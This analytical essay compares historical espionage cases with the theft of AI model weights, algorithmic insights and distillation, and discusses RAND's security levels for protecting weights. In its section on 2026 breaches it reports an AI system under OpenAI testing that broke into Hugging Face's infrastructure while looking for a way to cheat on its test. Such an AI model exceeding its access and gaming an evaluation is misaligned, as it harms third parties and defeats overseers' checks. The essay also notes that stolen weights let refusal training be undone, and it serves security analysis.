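The German armed forces enciphered their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. By spring 1941, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were getting valuable intelligence from German naval messages. They called this intelligence Ultra and used it to steer convoys away from submarines.

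Every use of Ultra risked revealing it. Britain told only a handful of senior naval officers where the information came from, and required a plausible cover story for any operation based on it. It sent the intelligence to commanders in a cipher that nobody could break, and enforced strict rules for storing it. German commanders became suspicious several times, but they mostly blamed spies, aircraft or radar. The German naval service that investigated was also responsible for the ciphers. When the war ended, Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, still did not know that his ciphers had been broken.

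Britain was more willing than Germany to doubt its own ciphers. Germany was reading some British naval messages too, but Britain worked this out and introduced a better cipher. The German navy had similar evidence that something was wrong but did not act on it effectively.

The secrecy around Ultra did not hold against the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, who had passed on the 1941 report about the atomic bomb, moved to Bletchley Park in 1942 and gave Soviet intelligence deciphered German messages. Britain was already sending Moscow some of the same intelligence but disguising its origin, which Cairncross revealed.

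Whether Germany and the Soviet Union learned Bletchley Park's secret depended as much on their spies as on British security. About 9,000 people worked there by 1945, so secrecy did not depend on keeping the staff tiny. Germany had no agent there, and the British security service controlled almost all the agents Germany thought it had in Britain. The Soviet Union, however, had willing informants with legitimate access. Britain's cover stories did much to deceive German analysts, but they could not stop an employee who chose to reveal the secret.

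### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

Xu Yanjun was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who collected foreign aviation technology. The federal appeals court opinion in his case, *United States v. Xu* (6th Cir. 2024), describes his method. He and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign companies to give paid talks in China. Before each visit he told Chinese aviation experts which technology he was after, and afterwards they assessed what he had obtained.

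In March 2017 one of these invitations went to David Zheng (no known relation to the GE Power case), who worked on composite fan blades at GE Aviation. He did not tell GE. Before the trip he copied five export-controlled training files to his own computer without permission. In China he met Xu, who was using a false name, and received $3,500.

The FBI began to investigate the trip and interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate in return for not being prosecuted, and the FBI then directed his correspondence with Xu. When Xu asked for design information in January 2018, GE supplied a two-page document marked as proprietary, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Xu then asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer, and later for the computer itself. Zheng said he could not travel to China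 but would be in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April. He was carrying $7,000 in cash and blank memory cards, and investigators also found a handwritten note with questions and a diagram about the fan blades.

The defence stopped the theft before Xu got the design he wanted, but only after the FBI noticed a trip that Zheng had concealed. GE then gave up only two pages, which drew Xu, an intelligence officer, to a place where he could be arrested.

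The same officer, Xu, had more success at the French aerospace company. Evidence at his trial showed that he was behind the malware an insider planted at its Suzhou office. GE therefore stopped one attempt in a larger campaign. Xu was sentenced to 20 years in prison but served less than seven. President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange, according to Fox News.

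### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Apple and others. In August 2025 it said its monitoring had let it identify a possible leak early, according to The Standard's *TSMC cracks down on potential trade secret breach initiates legal action*. The possible leak involved its 2-nanometre process, then its newest.

Calling this "early" is generous. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with chipmaking equipment. From August 2023 he persuaded former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops and photographed the screens with his phone, according to a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database, so he logged in with an unsuspecting colleague's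 account for about a year and sent Chen Li-ming more photographs.

TSMC reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025, nearly two years after the photographing began. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that investigators found TSMC's secrets in the supplier's cloud storage. The court gave Chen Li-ming ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh six, and Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected their appeals in July 2026.

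The defence failed against the supplier, because the thieves had already delivered the technology. Prosecutors said the supplier wanted to improve its equipment and sell more of it to TSMC. A supplier with that aim is a much smaller threat to TSMC than a rival chipmaker. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the technology had reached anyone else. But a Chinese chipmaker that had recruited the same engineer would have had the same two years to obtain it.

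A second case is closer to state theft. In July 2026 prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 documents for a planned semiconductor company in China. TSMC found the copying through an internal investigation and recovered all 21, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026). FTV News' *Ex-TSMC manager indicted for leaking secrets to Chinese firm* (2026) also says the case emerged from an investigation of a Chinese spy ring, so it is unclear how much credit TSMC deserves. If the allegations are right, the company may have caught him before he delivered the documents, though other copies may exist.

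Cameras are a recurring problem for monitoring. In August 2026 prosecutors charged a former engineer at Nanya, a Taiwanese memory-chip maker, with secretly filming confidential information to get a well-paid job in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026). Software that looks for large file transfers would miss such filming. But somebody has to open a file before anyone can photograph it, so logging who opens which files, and checking whether their work requires it, can still reveal the thief.

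### What stopped the 38 failed attempts

Kao and Tadepalli say the 38 failed attempts in their data usually failed because someone detected and stopped them. They give Lee's arrest as an example but do not break down the causes, so their data can't show whether employers, police or border officers detected most of the attempts.

Detection would look like the main cause of failure even if it weren't, because an attempt enters the dataset only if somebody discovers it. If a thief gives up because the files are on a computer they cannot reach, there is usually no court case to count. We can therefore learn little from the 38 failures about how well locks, isolated networks or strict limits on access work.

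Other cases suggest that many insiders get caught when they travel. The authorities acted against Lee, Linwei Ding, Hanjuan Jin and Yu Long around the time of a trip abroad. But a thief can send files over the internet without passing a border officer, so airport arrests do little to protect secrets that fit in a file.

A quick response can help, but it may not recover everything. Xiaorong You, the chemist who photographed her screen at Coca-Cola, later copied files from her next employer, Eastman, to a USB drive. Eastman fired her the next day and sent employees home with her to collect the drive, according to the Sixth Circuit. The drive also held Coca-Cola's files. But she had also copied files to an online account, and collecting the drive did not remove those copies.

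### The loss of NSA and CIA hacking tools

The NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) both develop tools for breaking into other countries' computers. Both lost some of those tools in the 2010s, although neither was short of money or expertise.

In the spring of 2016, Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had helped to build the CIA's tools, copied material about them from a network separated from the internet. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. In 2024 a court sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

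A CIA task force reviewed the loss in October 2017. It estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range so wide that the agency must have lacked good records. Staff had shared administrators' passwords, and the CIA had not compartmented most of its sensitive tools. The network had no effective controls on removable drives, users could reach old data indefinitely, and the agency did not monitor their activity on it. The task force blamed a culture that put building tools ahead of protecting them.

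The CIA also admitted that it had not noticed the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. If a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. The Navy had likewise failed to detect Walker's thefts, but the CIA learned of its loss because this thief wanted publicity.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing the NSA's hacking tools, and nobody has publicly established how it got them. North Korea used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack within about a month of its release in April 2017, and Russia used it in the NotPetya attack that June. Unlike a jet engine, a finished hacking tool needs little tacit knowledge to use.

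Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took secrets home for about two decades, and Nghia Pho, an NSA employee, did so for about five years. Prosecutors did not publicly connect either man with the Shadow Brokers. The press reported that Russian hackers had obtained NSA material from an employee's home computer.

No published official review explains the Shadow Brokers' theft, but the Defense Department's inspector general examined the NSA's security in August 2016, three years after the contractor Edward Snowden took a large collection of its documents. The inspector general found that the agency still had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its systems or the number allowed to move data, as it had promised, and had not fully installed the technology to oversee its most privileged users.

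An owner can also lose a tool by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the first Shadow Brokers release. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools from an attack it had observed, which better protection of the NSA's own copies would not have prevented.

### How victims change afterwards

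Google changed its defences more than most victims did. Before Operation Aurora, it trusted computers on its internal network more than those outside, as most companies did, so an intruder who took over one employee's computer could use it to look for others. Google responded with a system called BeyondCorp, which largely removed the advantage of being inside the network. Whenever an employee opens an internal application, whether in the office or in a café, the system checks who the person is, whether Google manages and trusts the device, and whether that person may use that application.

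BeyondCorp makes it harder to move from an unimportant computer to an important secret. Google has not announced another theft like Aurora since, but as Walker's case shows, that is weak evidence. The evidence is better for the physical security keys that Google's employees must plug in or tap when they log in. In 2018 Google, which had more than 85,000 employees, said it had confirmed no takeovers of their work accounts through deceptive messages since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. The figure comes from Google and covers only takeovers it knew about, but it measures the outcome that the keys should prevent.

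None of this stopped Ding, a real employee with permission to read the files, because a system that checks identity and device will correctly let such a person in.

Kao and Tadepalli found little evidence that firms become more secretive after an espionage incident. Victims were 20 to 30% less likely to file any patents in the next five to ten years, but they also spent less on research. Their patents per dollar of research did not fall, and those that still patented were no less likely to do so with inventors in China. Other firms in the same industry did not become more secretive either.

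The number of Asian scientists at victim firms fell by about 50% within five years, compared with 30% for other scientists. The difference was only marginally significant. Kao and Tadepalli think Asian scientists probably had better offers elsewhere, since employees' reviews did not describe the firms as less inclusive. Reviews are a rough way to detect discrimination, so this explanation is tentative.

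These results do not show that victims neglected security, because patents and hiring measure how much a company shares. A company can restrict passwords, log file access and isolate its most valuable data without changing either. Companies may also have decided that collaboration is worth more than the risk of another theft. That can be sensible for a company with many products, but less so for one that gets most of its value from a single secret.

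### Comparing the measures

The evidence on defences against spies comes from individual cases, because nobody has run a trial comparing organisations with and without a given defence. These cases show how a defence can work or fail more clearly than they show how often it does.

| Measure | Evidence for it | Evidence of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Few naval officers knew the source of Ultra | Some people need access, as Klaus Fuchs did |
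| Two-person control | Mostly the logic of the rule | Walker recruited a friend and relatives |
| Compartmentation | Oscar Seborer knew only part of the bomb | A TSMC engineer borrowed a colleague's account |
| Isolated networks | The F-35's most vital systems were reportedly out of intruders' reach | Schulte copied files from an isolated network |
| Monitoring of copying | TSMC found a leak that had gone on for nearly two years | Photographs and notes can avoid it |
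| Deception | The FBI drew Xu to Belgium | The defender must first know whom to deceive |
| Prosecution | It removes individual thieves | South Korean leaks continued at a steady rate despite heavier penalties |

Reducing access is the defence with the clearest logic. If each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance of passing on the secret, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 1,000 people and 10% with 100. But the people who keep access are often senior staff who know the most, so the harm from a leak may not fall as much as its probability.

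Two-person control means that nobody can reach the secret alone. If one employee in 1,000 would steal, the chance that two employees picked at random would both steal is one in a million. But thieves choose their partners, as Walker did when he formed a ring with his friend, his brother and his son. An honest partner who is too trusting also fails as a check, as when Ding's colleague scanned Ding's badge for him. The rule works better if the employer chooses the pairs, changes them often and makes each person responsible for understanding what the other is doing.

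Isolating a network makes intrusion much harder but not impossible. In 2008, malware from a flash drive spread to the US military's classified networks. Isolation protects even less against insiders unless the owner also controls drives, phones and printed copies, which the CIA failed to do. Monitoring partly makes up for this weakness, but only if the employer acts on the warnings, and GE did not do so in Xiaoqing Zheng's case.

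Deception and prosecution both depend on finding the thief first. Xu's case combined them well, but it took months of work by the FBI and the cooperation of an engineer. There is little evidence that prosecution deters states. An intelligence officer who expects his government to exchange him for foreign prisoners has less to fear from prosecution than an engineer with a career to lose, and a hacker who stays in his own country has the least to fear.

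No measure covers every route to theft, so a strong defence against one kind of thief can leave most of the risk in place. Suppose insiders and intruders each account for half of the risk to a secret. An isolated network that stops 90% of intruders and no insiders still leaves 55% of the original risk. Doubling spending on isolation could remove at most another five percentage points, while a measure that stopped a fifth of insiders would remove ten.

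## Model weights compared with earlier secrets

Xiaorong You photographed Coca-Cola's formulas from her screen, and a former Samsung researcher allegedly copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. Nobody could take a frontier model's weights in either way. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) includes Amazon Ergo in its comparison, a model with about 1.1 trillion weights. Those weights fit on a portable drive, but photographing them from a screen that showed 5,000 at a time would take 220 million photographs, or about seven years at one per second.

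| | Bomb design | Jet engine | Memory-chip process | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the secret | A description and some drawings | Drawings and manufacturing methods for thousands of parts | Hundreds of manufacturing steps | About a terabyte |
| Who or what needs access | Senior designers | Many engineers and suppliers | Many engineers | Few people, but every server that runs the model |
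| Trace of copying | None if a designer remembers it | None if a rival buys an engine and takes it apart | Little if the thief photographs a screen | A large file transfer |
| Know-how needed to use it | A great deal | A great deal | A great deal | Little |
| What else the thief needs | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Special alloys and casting equipment | A chip factory | One or two servers, and hundreds for heavy use |
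| Useful life | Decades | Decades | Years | Months |

Model weights are harder to carry away unnoticed than the earlier secrets, and they go out of date much sooner. But a thief who gets them can use them almost immediately.

### Size, access and traces

An owner could notice the theft of a terabyte, but only if they were watching for it. Sending 1.1 terabytes over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second would take about a day. An intruder who sent one megabit per second would need about 100 days, which is less than the median time that spies stayed undetected in Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The intruders in the F-35 programme reportedly copied several terabytes, and the CIA did not notice when Joshua Schulte took at least 180 gigabytes. Model weights are therefore too large to memorise, write down or photograph, but their size doesn't prevent theft by computer.

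A bomb design could stay in a safe when nobody was working on it, but model weights have to be in the memory of every machine that answers customers' requests, so a company that serves a model from many data centres has many copies to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists the five settings that RAND's 2024 study considered: training, research, internal use, public access through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to the model) and installation on a customer's premises.

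Far fewer people than machines need a copy of a model's weights, because customers and most employees can use the model without handling the file. A jet-engine maker doesn't have that advantage, because its customers receive the engine and can take it apart.

### Running a stolen model

China needed about 20 years to get its WS-10 fighter engine into service, even though its engineers had foreign engines to study. Learning to run a stolen model would take far less time. Many companies already run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and their engineers could run a stolen one with much the same software. An unusual architecture might add some weeks of work. The closest earlier case is the NSA's hacking tools, one of which North Korea used within about a month of its release.

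The thief also needs chips to run the model. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, but Ergo's size gives a rough idea of the hardware required. Nvidia's H200 chip, on sale since 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has about 1.1 terabytes. At one byte per weight, a model of Ergo's size would fill that memory and leave no room for the data it was processing, so the thief would need two servers. At half a byte per weight, one server would be enough, though the model's output would be somewhat worse.

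Heavy use takes more hardware. If each server can handle 50 tasks at once, a state that wants the model to work on 10,000 would need 200 servers with 1,600 chips. At $400,000 per server, that would cost $80 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek alone had spent well over $500 million on hardware, so a shortage of chips would not keep China from using a stolen model at this scale. A shortage could be a serious obstacle for North Korea. Export controls on chips limit how widely a thief can use the weights, but they can't make the weights useless in the way that a lack of plutonium makes a bomb design useless.

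### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Stolen weights are most valuable while they are better than anything the thief could download for free. Raschka measures that advantage by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

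Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag at about four months on an index from the research group Epoch AI, and at 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries, puts the lag at up to a year, based on 2025 data.

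The lag may be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China objected that a six-month lag no longer holds in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is close to Barry's estimate, so the two reports disagree less than the committees' wording suggests.

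By Raschka's measure, a thief who copied Claude Fable 5.1 on the day of its release would have had about two months before anyone could download a model with the same score. Models with the same score can differ in ability on particular tasks, so the advantage may have lasted longer for some uses.

Gekker and colleagues warn that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". An advantage of years is hard to reconcile with a lag of three to seven months, at least for models already on sale. It is more plausible for models that developers keep private, because public comparisons leave them out. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release a model that does.

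A state that wanted to keep up by stealing model weights would also have to steal again every few months, whereas a spy had to steal the design of the first plutonium bomb only once. If each theft had a 25% chance of being discovered, the owner would have a 68% chance of discovering at least one of four thefts in a year.

### What the thief gains

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, sets out the possible motives. The clearest gain is unrestricted use of the model. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, but someone who has the weights can undo this with further training. The House committees say doing so to an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

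The thief also escapes monitoring. Anthropic caught the Chinese group that was hacking with Claude Code because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's systems. If the group had run its own copy of the model, Anthropic would not have seen the requests.

Banerjee also sees decent value in stealing a model before its release, especially if the model speeds up AI research. If a private model let its developer work five times as fast, the developer would do 30 months' worth of research at the old pace in six months, while a rival without the model would do six. A rival that stole the model could also do 30 if it had enough chips and researchers. The theft would keep the gap from growing by 24 months' worth of work, but it would not be enough to put the rival ahead.

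Money is a weaker motive. Banerjee thinks a state such as Russia could not sell access to a stolen model as cheaply as OpenAI sells its own, because it has fewer chips and serves fewer customers. Other states might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth that much if a free model were only a few months behind. Selling access would also expose the thief, because a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then enter that phrase into a suspicious service to check whether it is running the stolen model.

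The thief learns little from the weights about how to build the next model. The weights reveal the architecture, but not which data the developer chose, which training methods it used or which expensive experiments failed. Banerjee allows one exception: if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief might get the model to repeat them. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's methods too. That seems likely for an intruder with access to the whole network, but less so for one who reaches only a server that runs the model.

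### Algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights "the capacity to build frontier AI", whereas weights are one finished model. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more useful. A company that had stolen the idea before it was published would have had no model to run, but it could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

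Such methods save a lot of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. But stolen methods can't make up for every shortage. Suppose a leading company has ten times as many chips as a rival and is a year ahead in methods. Its overall advantage is about thirtyfold. The rival could cut that to tenfold by stealing the methods, but only if it had the data and engineers to apply them.

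Insights are harder to contain than weights because many are small. Some take a few sentences to explain, and experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even a very important one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The same insight may also exist in code, documents and people's memories, so securing only one of these doesn't protect it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in 2025 and list 44 ways for an attacker to get insights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to supply chains. Of the 44, 38 also apply to weights. The other six are not in RAND's earlier list for weights, and they include drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, learning them from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

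The count understates the difference. Watching a screen would at most help a thief prepare to steal weights, but it could be enough to steal an insight. The experts considered human intelligence the most serious threat, and rated some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs. These are judgements by a small group, not a tally of real thefts, but they fit the earlier cases, in which people who explained things, such as Klaus Fuchs and Dongfan Chung, were especially valuable. Linwei Ding's files also belong with insights, since the trade secrets in his case included no weights.

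### Distillation

A company that can't steal a model can imitate it. In distillation, engineers send many requests to an existing model, collect its answers and train their own model on them. Distillation is common and legitimate when a company distills its own model or has permission. American developers' terms of use forbid outsiders to build rival models this way.

The most serious official accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around restrictions on access from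 China, and spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection.

None of the six appears to have publicly answered the specific allegations by early December 2026. The House committees repeat the accusation, but they drew on the advisory, so they do not independently confirm it.

The advisory has at least one problem with dates. It says DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither can have helped train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period they give is wrong. This doesn't refute the general charge, but it is a reason to treat the details with care.

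The agencies say the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. Knowing about a campaign is different from ordering it, so the advisory does not establish state theft in the sense used for the DuPont case. It is also unclear whether the campaigns were lawful. A model's answers are not secret from paying customers, and reverse engineering is lawful, but a buyer who hides behind a proxy may be guilty of misrepresentation, which is unlawful.

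The agencies also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. Judging by the number of tokens, its role seems narrower. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1% of that. This is too little to replace the initial training, in which a model learns language and facts, but it could matter a great deal in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason, write software or carry out long tasks. DeepSeek, for example, improved several models much smaller than R1 by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1.

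Distillation may also make a company's training look cheaper than it was. The agencies say DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek itself had said the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

| | Stolen weights | Stolen insights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | The complete model | Methods for building models | An imitation of some abilities |
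| What else the taker needs | Chips to run it | Chips, data and researchers | Chips and a model to improve |
| Can it reach unreleased models? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who could notice | Whoever monitors the files | Often nobody | The company that answers the requests |

Distillation doesn't copy the weights, the architecture or anything the original model won't output. It also misses skills that the imitator's requests didn't test. Many developers hide their models' full reasoning, although the agencies say some of the Chinese companies found ways to extract it. The imitator also has to wait for a model's release, which is one reason open-weight models remain months behind.

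Distillation makes the theft of weights less urgent for a state, because it is cheap and easy to repeat, and the penalty for discovery is usually a closed account. Distillation may also help explain why the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one in December 2026. Another explanation is that the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

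The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts and alter the answers those accounts receive to make them less useful for training. If that works, open-weight models could fall further behind, and stolen weights would become more valuable. A thief with the weights could distil the model without any limit on requests and see reasoning that the developer hides from customers. Banerjee is right that weights reveal little about the methods for building the next model, but a stolen model would be an excellent source of training data.

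### Leaks and breaches so far

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get them back. In January 2024 a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model from the French company Mistral appeared under the name Miqu on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

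Neither leak required a break-in, because both companies had given the weights to outsiders. Limiting who receives a copy would have done more to prevent the leaks than better protection against hackers would have.

Intruders have also broken into AI companies without getting weights. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. The public learned of the theft more than a year after it happened.

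Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights. They added that AI data centres might be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

Two breaches in 2026 came closer. In July an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The system was a set of models that OpenAI was testing, which were looking for a way to cheat on the test. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

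In October intruders twice breached Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. They first used the company's internal credentials, and later entered through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. For a limited number of accounts, they reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that the data included unfinished model weights. Reports differ on which breach exposed what. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the first, while Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, places the loss of datasets and other AI data in the second.

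Fireworks blamed the first breach on a criminal group that wanted money. According to 杨, the attackers were after access tokens they could resell to people who wanted to use AI models at someone else's expense. The weights belonged to customers' unfinished models, so this was not a case of a state stealing a frontier model. But it shows that a company can lose weights through a supplier, or through its supplier's supplier.

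Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights between December 2025 and 5 December 2026. As with John Walker's sale of the US Navy's cipher material, the absence of a known theft is only weak evidence that none happened. People learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because somebody posted the files, but a state that copied a model for its own use would have good reason to keep quiet.

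## What it takes to protect weights from a state

Companies and officials now discuss the security of model weights mostly in terms from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 18 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. The others came from government, the security industry and research on insider threats. With their help, RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories that range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. It then defined five kinds of attacker by operational capacity (OC) and five matching security levels (SL).

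| Attacker | Rough size of one operation | Example | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hacker | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Criminal group, disgruntled employee | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support | Standard operation by a leading cyber power | SL4 |
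| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state infrastructure | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | SL5 |

The categories describe operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A leading state that made a company's weights one of its top priorities would therefore be an OC5 attacker. RAND says that systems at the first four security levels "can likely thwart" the matching attacker, but it makes a weaker claim for SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

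### What the feasibility scores mean

RAND scored each method's chance of working from 1 (at most 20%) to 5 (more than 80%) for each kind of attacker. The scores assume a single operation against an average technology company with only basic (SL1) security. Getting a spy hired, for example, scores 1 for criminals, 3 (a 40 to 60% chance) for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one.

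A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The scores therefore don't measure the chance of losing a model, and they are weak evidence about a company with good security.

They are also rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed most about the strongest attackers, especially about how many zero-days states can use and how well they can exploit side channels, such as a computer's radio emissions. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

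More published data would probably not settle this. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. So the advice for SL1 to SL3 is much better supported than the advice for SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most against a determined state.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
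| Location of the weights | A few central, dedicated systems | Physically separate systems with hardware limits on outgoing data | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof hardware |
| Access | Only through restricted software; at most 20 people can make copies | Changes to that software wait at least 24 hours for review | Nobody works with the system alone |
| Staff | Background checks and an insider-threat programme | Checks like those for US nuclear-weapons personnel | Personal protection for key staff |
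| Security team | At least two dozen people, or 5% of staff if that is more | About 100 people | Adds specialists who search for zero-days |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A security layer is independent if it would still protect the weights after every other layer had failed. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting past each independent layer, two layers would let through 25% of attacks and eight would let through 0.4%. The hard part is keeping the layers independent, because one administrator may be able to switch off several of them.

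Even SL3 affects research, because many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights. At SL4 a developer probably couldn't use an ordinary cloud service, and popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it relies on so many outside components. The security team could also veto product decisions. At SL5 the developer would leave a broken system offline if the only way to repair it was to connect an outside device.

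RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens, and others thought that was unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND proposes letting researchers run experiments through software that returns results without releasing the weights. This seems the better approach, since most researchers don't need a copy.

### How long a copy takes to leave

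Another dispute concerned limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A 2-terabyte file, which contains 16 trillion bits, takes about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

That would give the owner six months to notice. But a thief may not need all 2 terabytes. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a copy with four bits per weight is a quarter of the size and still works fairly well. Part of a model may also be useful by itself. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the data worth stealing is at most a tenth of the file's size.

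RAND's example limit for SL4 is also much stricter than 1 megabit per second. It would cap outgoing data at about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or an average of 25 kilobits per second.

| What the thief copies | 100 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second | 25 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
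| A compressed copy, 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 46 days | 5 years |
| A tenth of the file, 0.2 terabytes | 4 hours | 19 days | 2 years |

Spies often go unnoticed for more than 46 days, so limiting transfers to 1 megabit per second would often fail to stop a thief from taking a compressed copy. At 25 kilobits per second, even the smallest copy would take two years to transfer, and free models would probably have overtaken it by then.

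The strict limit is hard to combine with a public service. At 18 bits per token, 25 kilobits per second carries about 1,400 tokens per second, enough for 28 conversations at 50 tokens per second each. A developer could serve more customers by giving each of 200 servers its own allowance, but an intruder who controlled all 200 could copy a different part of the file from each and have all of it in about 37 days. This helps explain why some of RAND's experts called such limits incredibly useful while others called them ineffective and very costly. The limits suit a research system with modest output much better than a system that answers millions of customers.

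Limiting how much data can leave over the network doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. It may even create more opportunities to do so, because the developer then has to move its own large files on drives. The limit also doesn't prevent distillation or the theft of algorithmic insights.

### What developers promise

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of frontier models. Most of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary.

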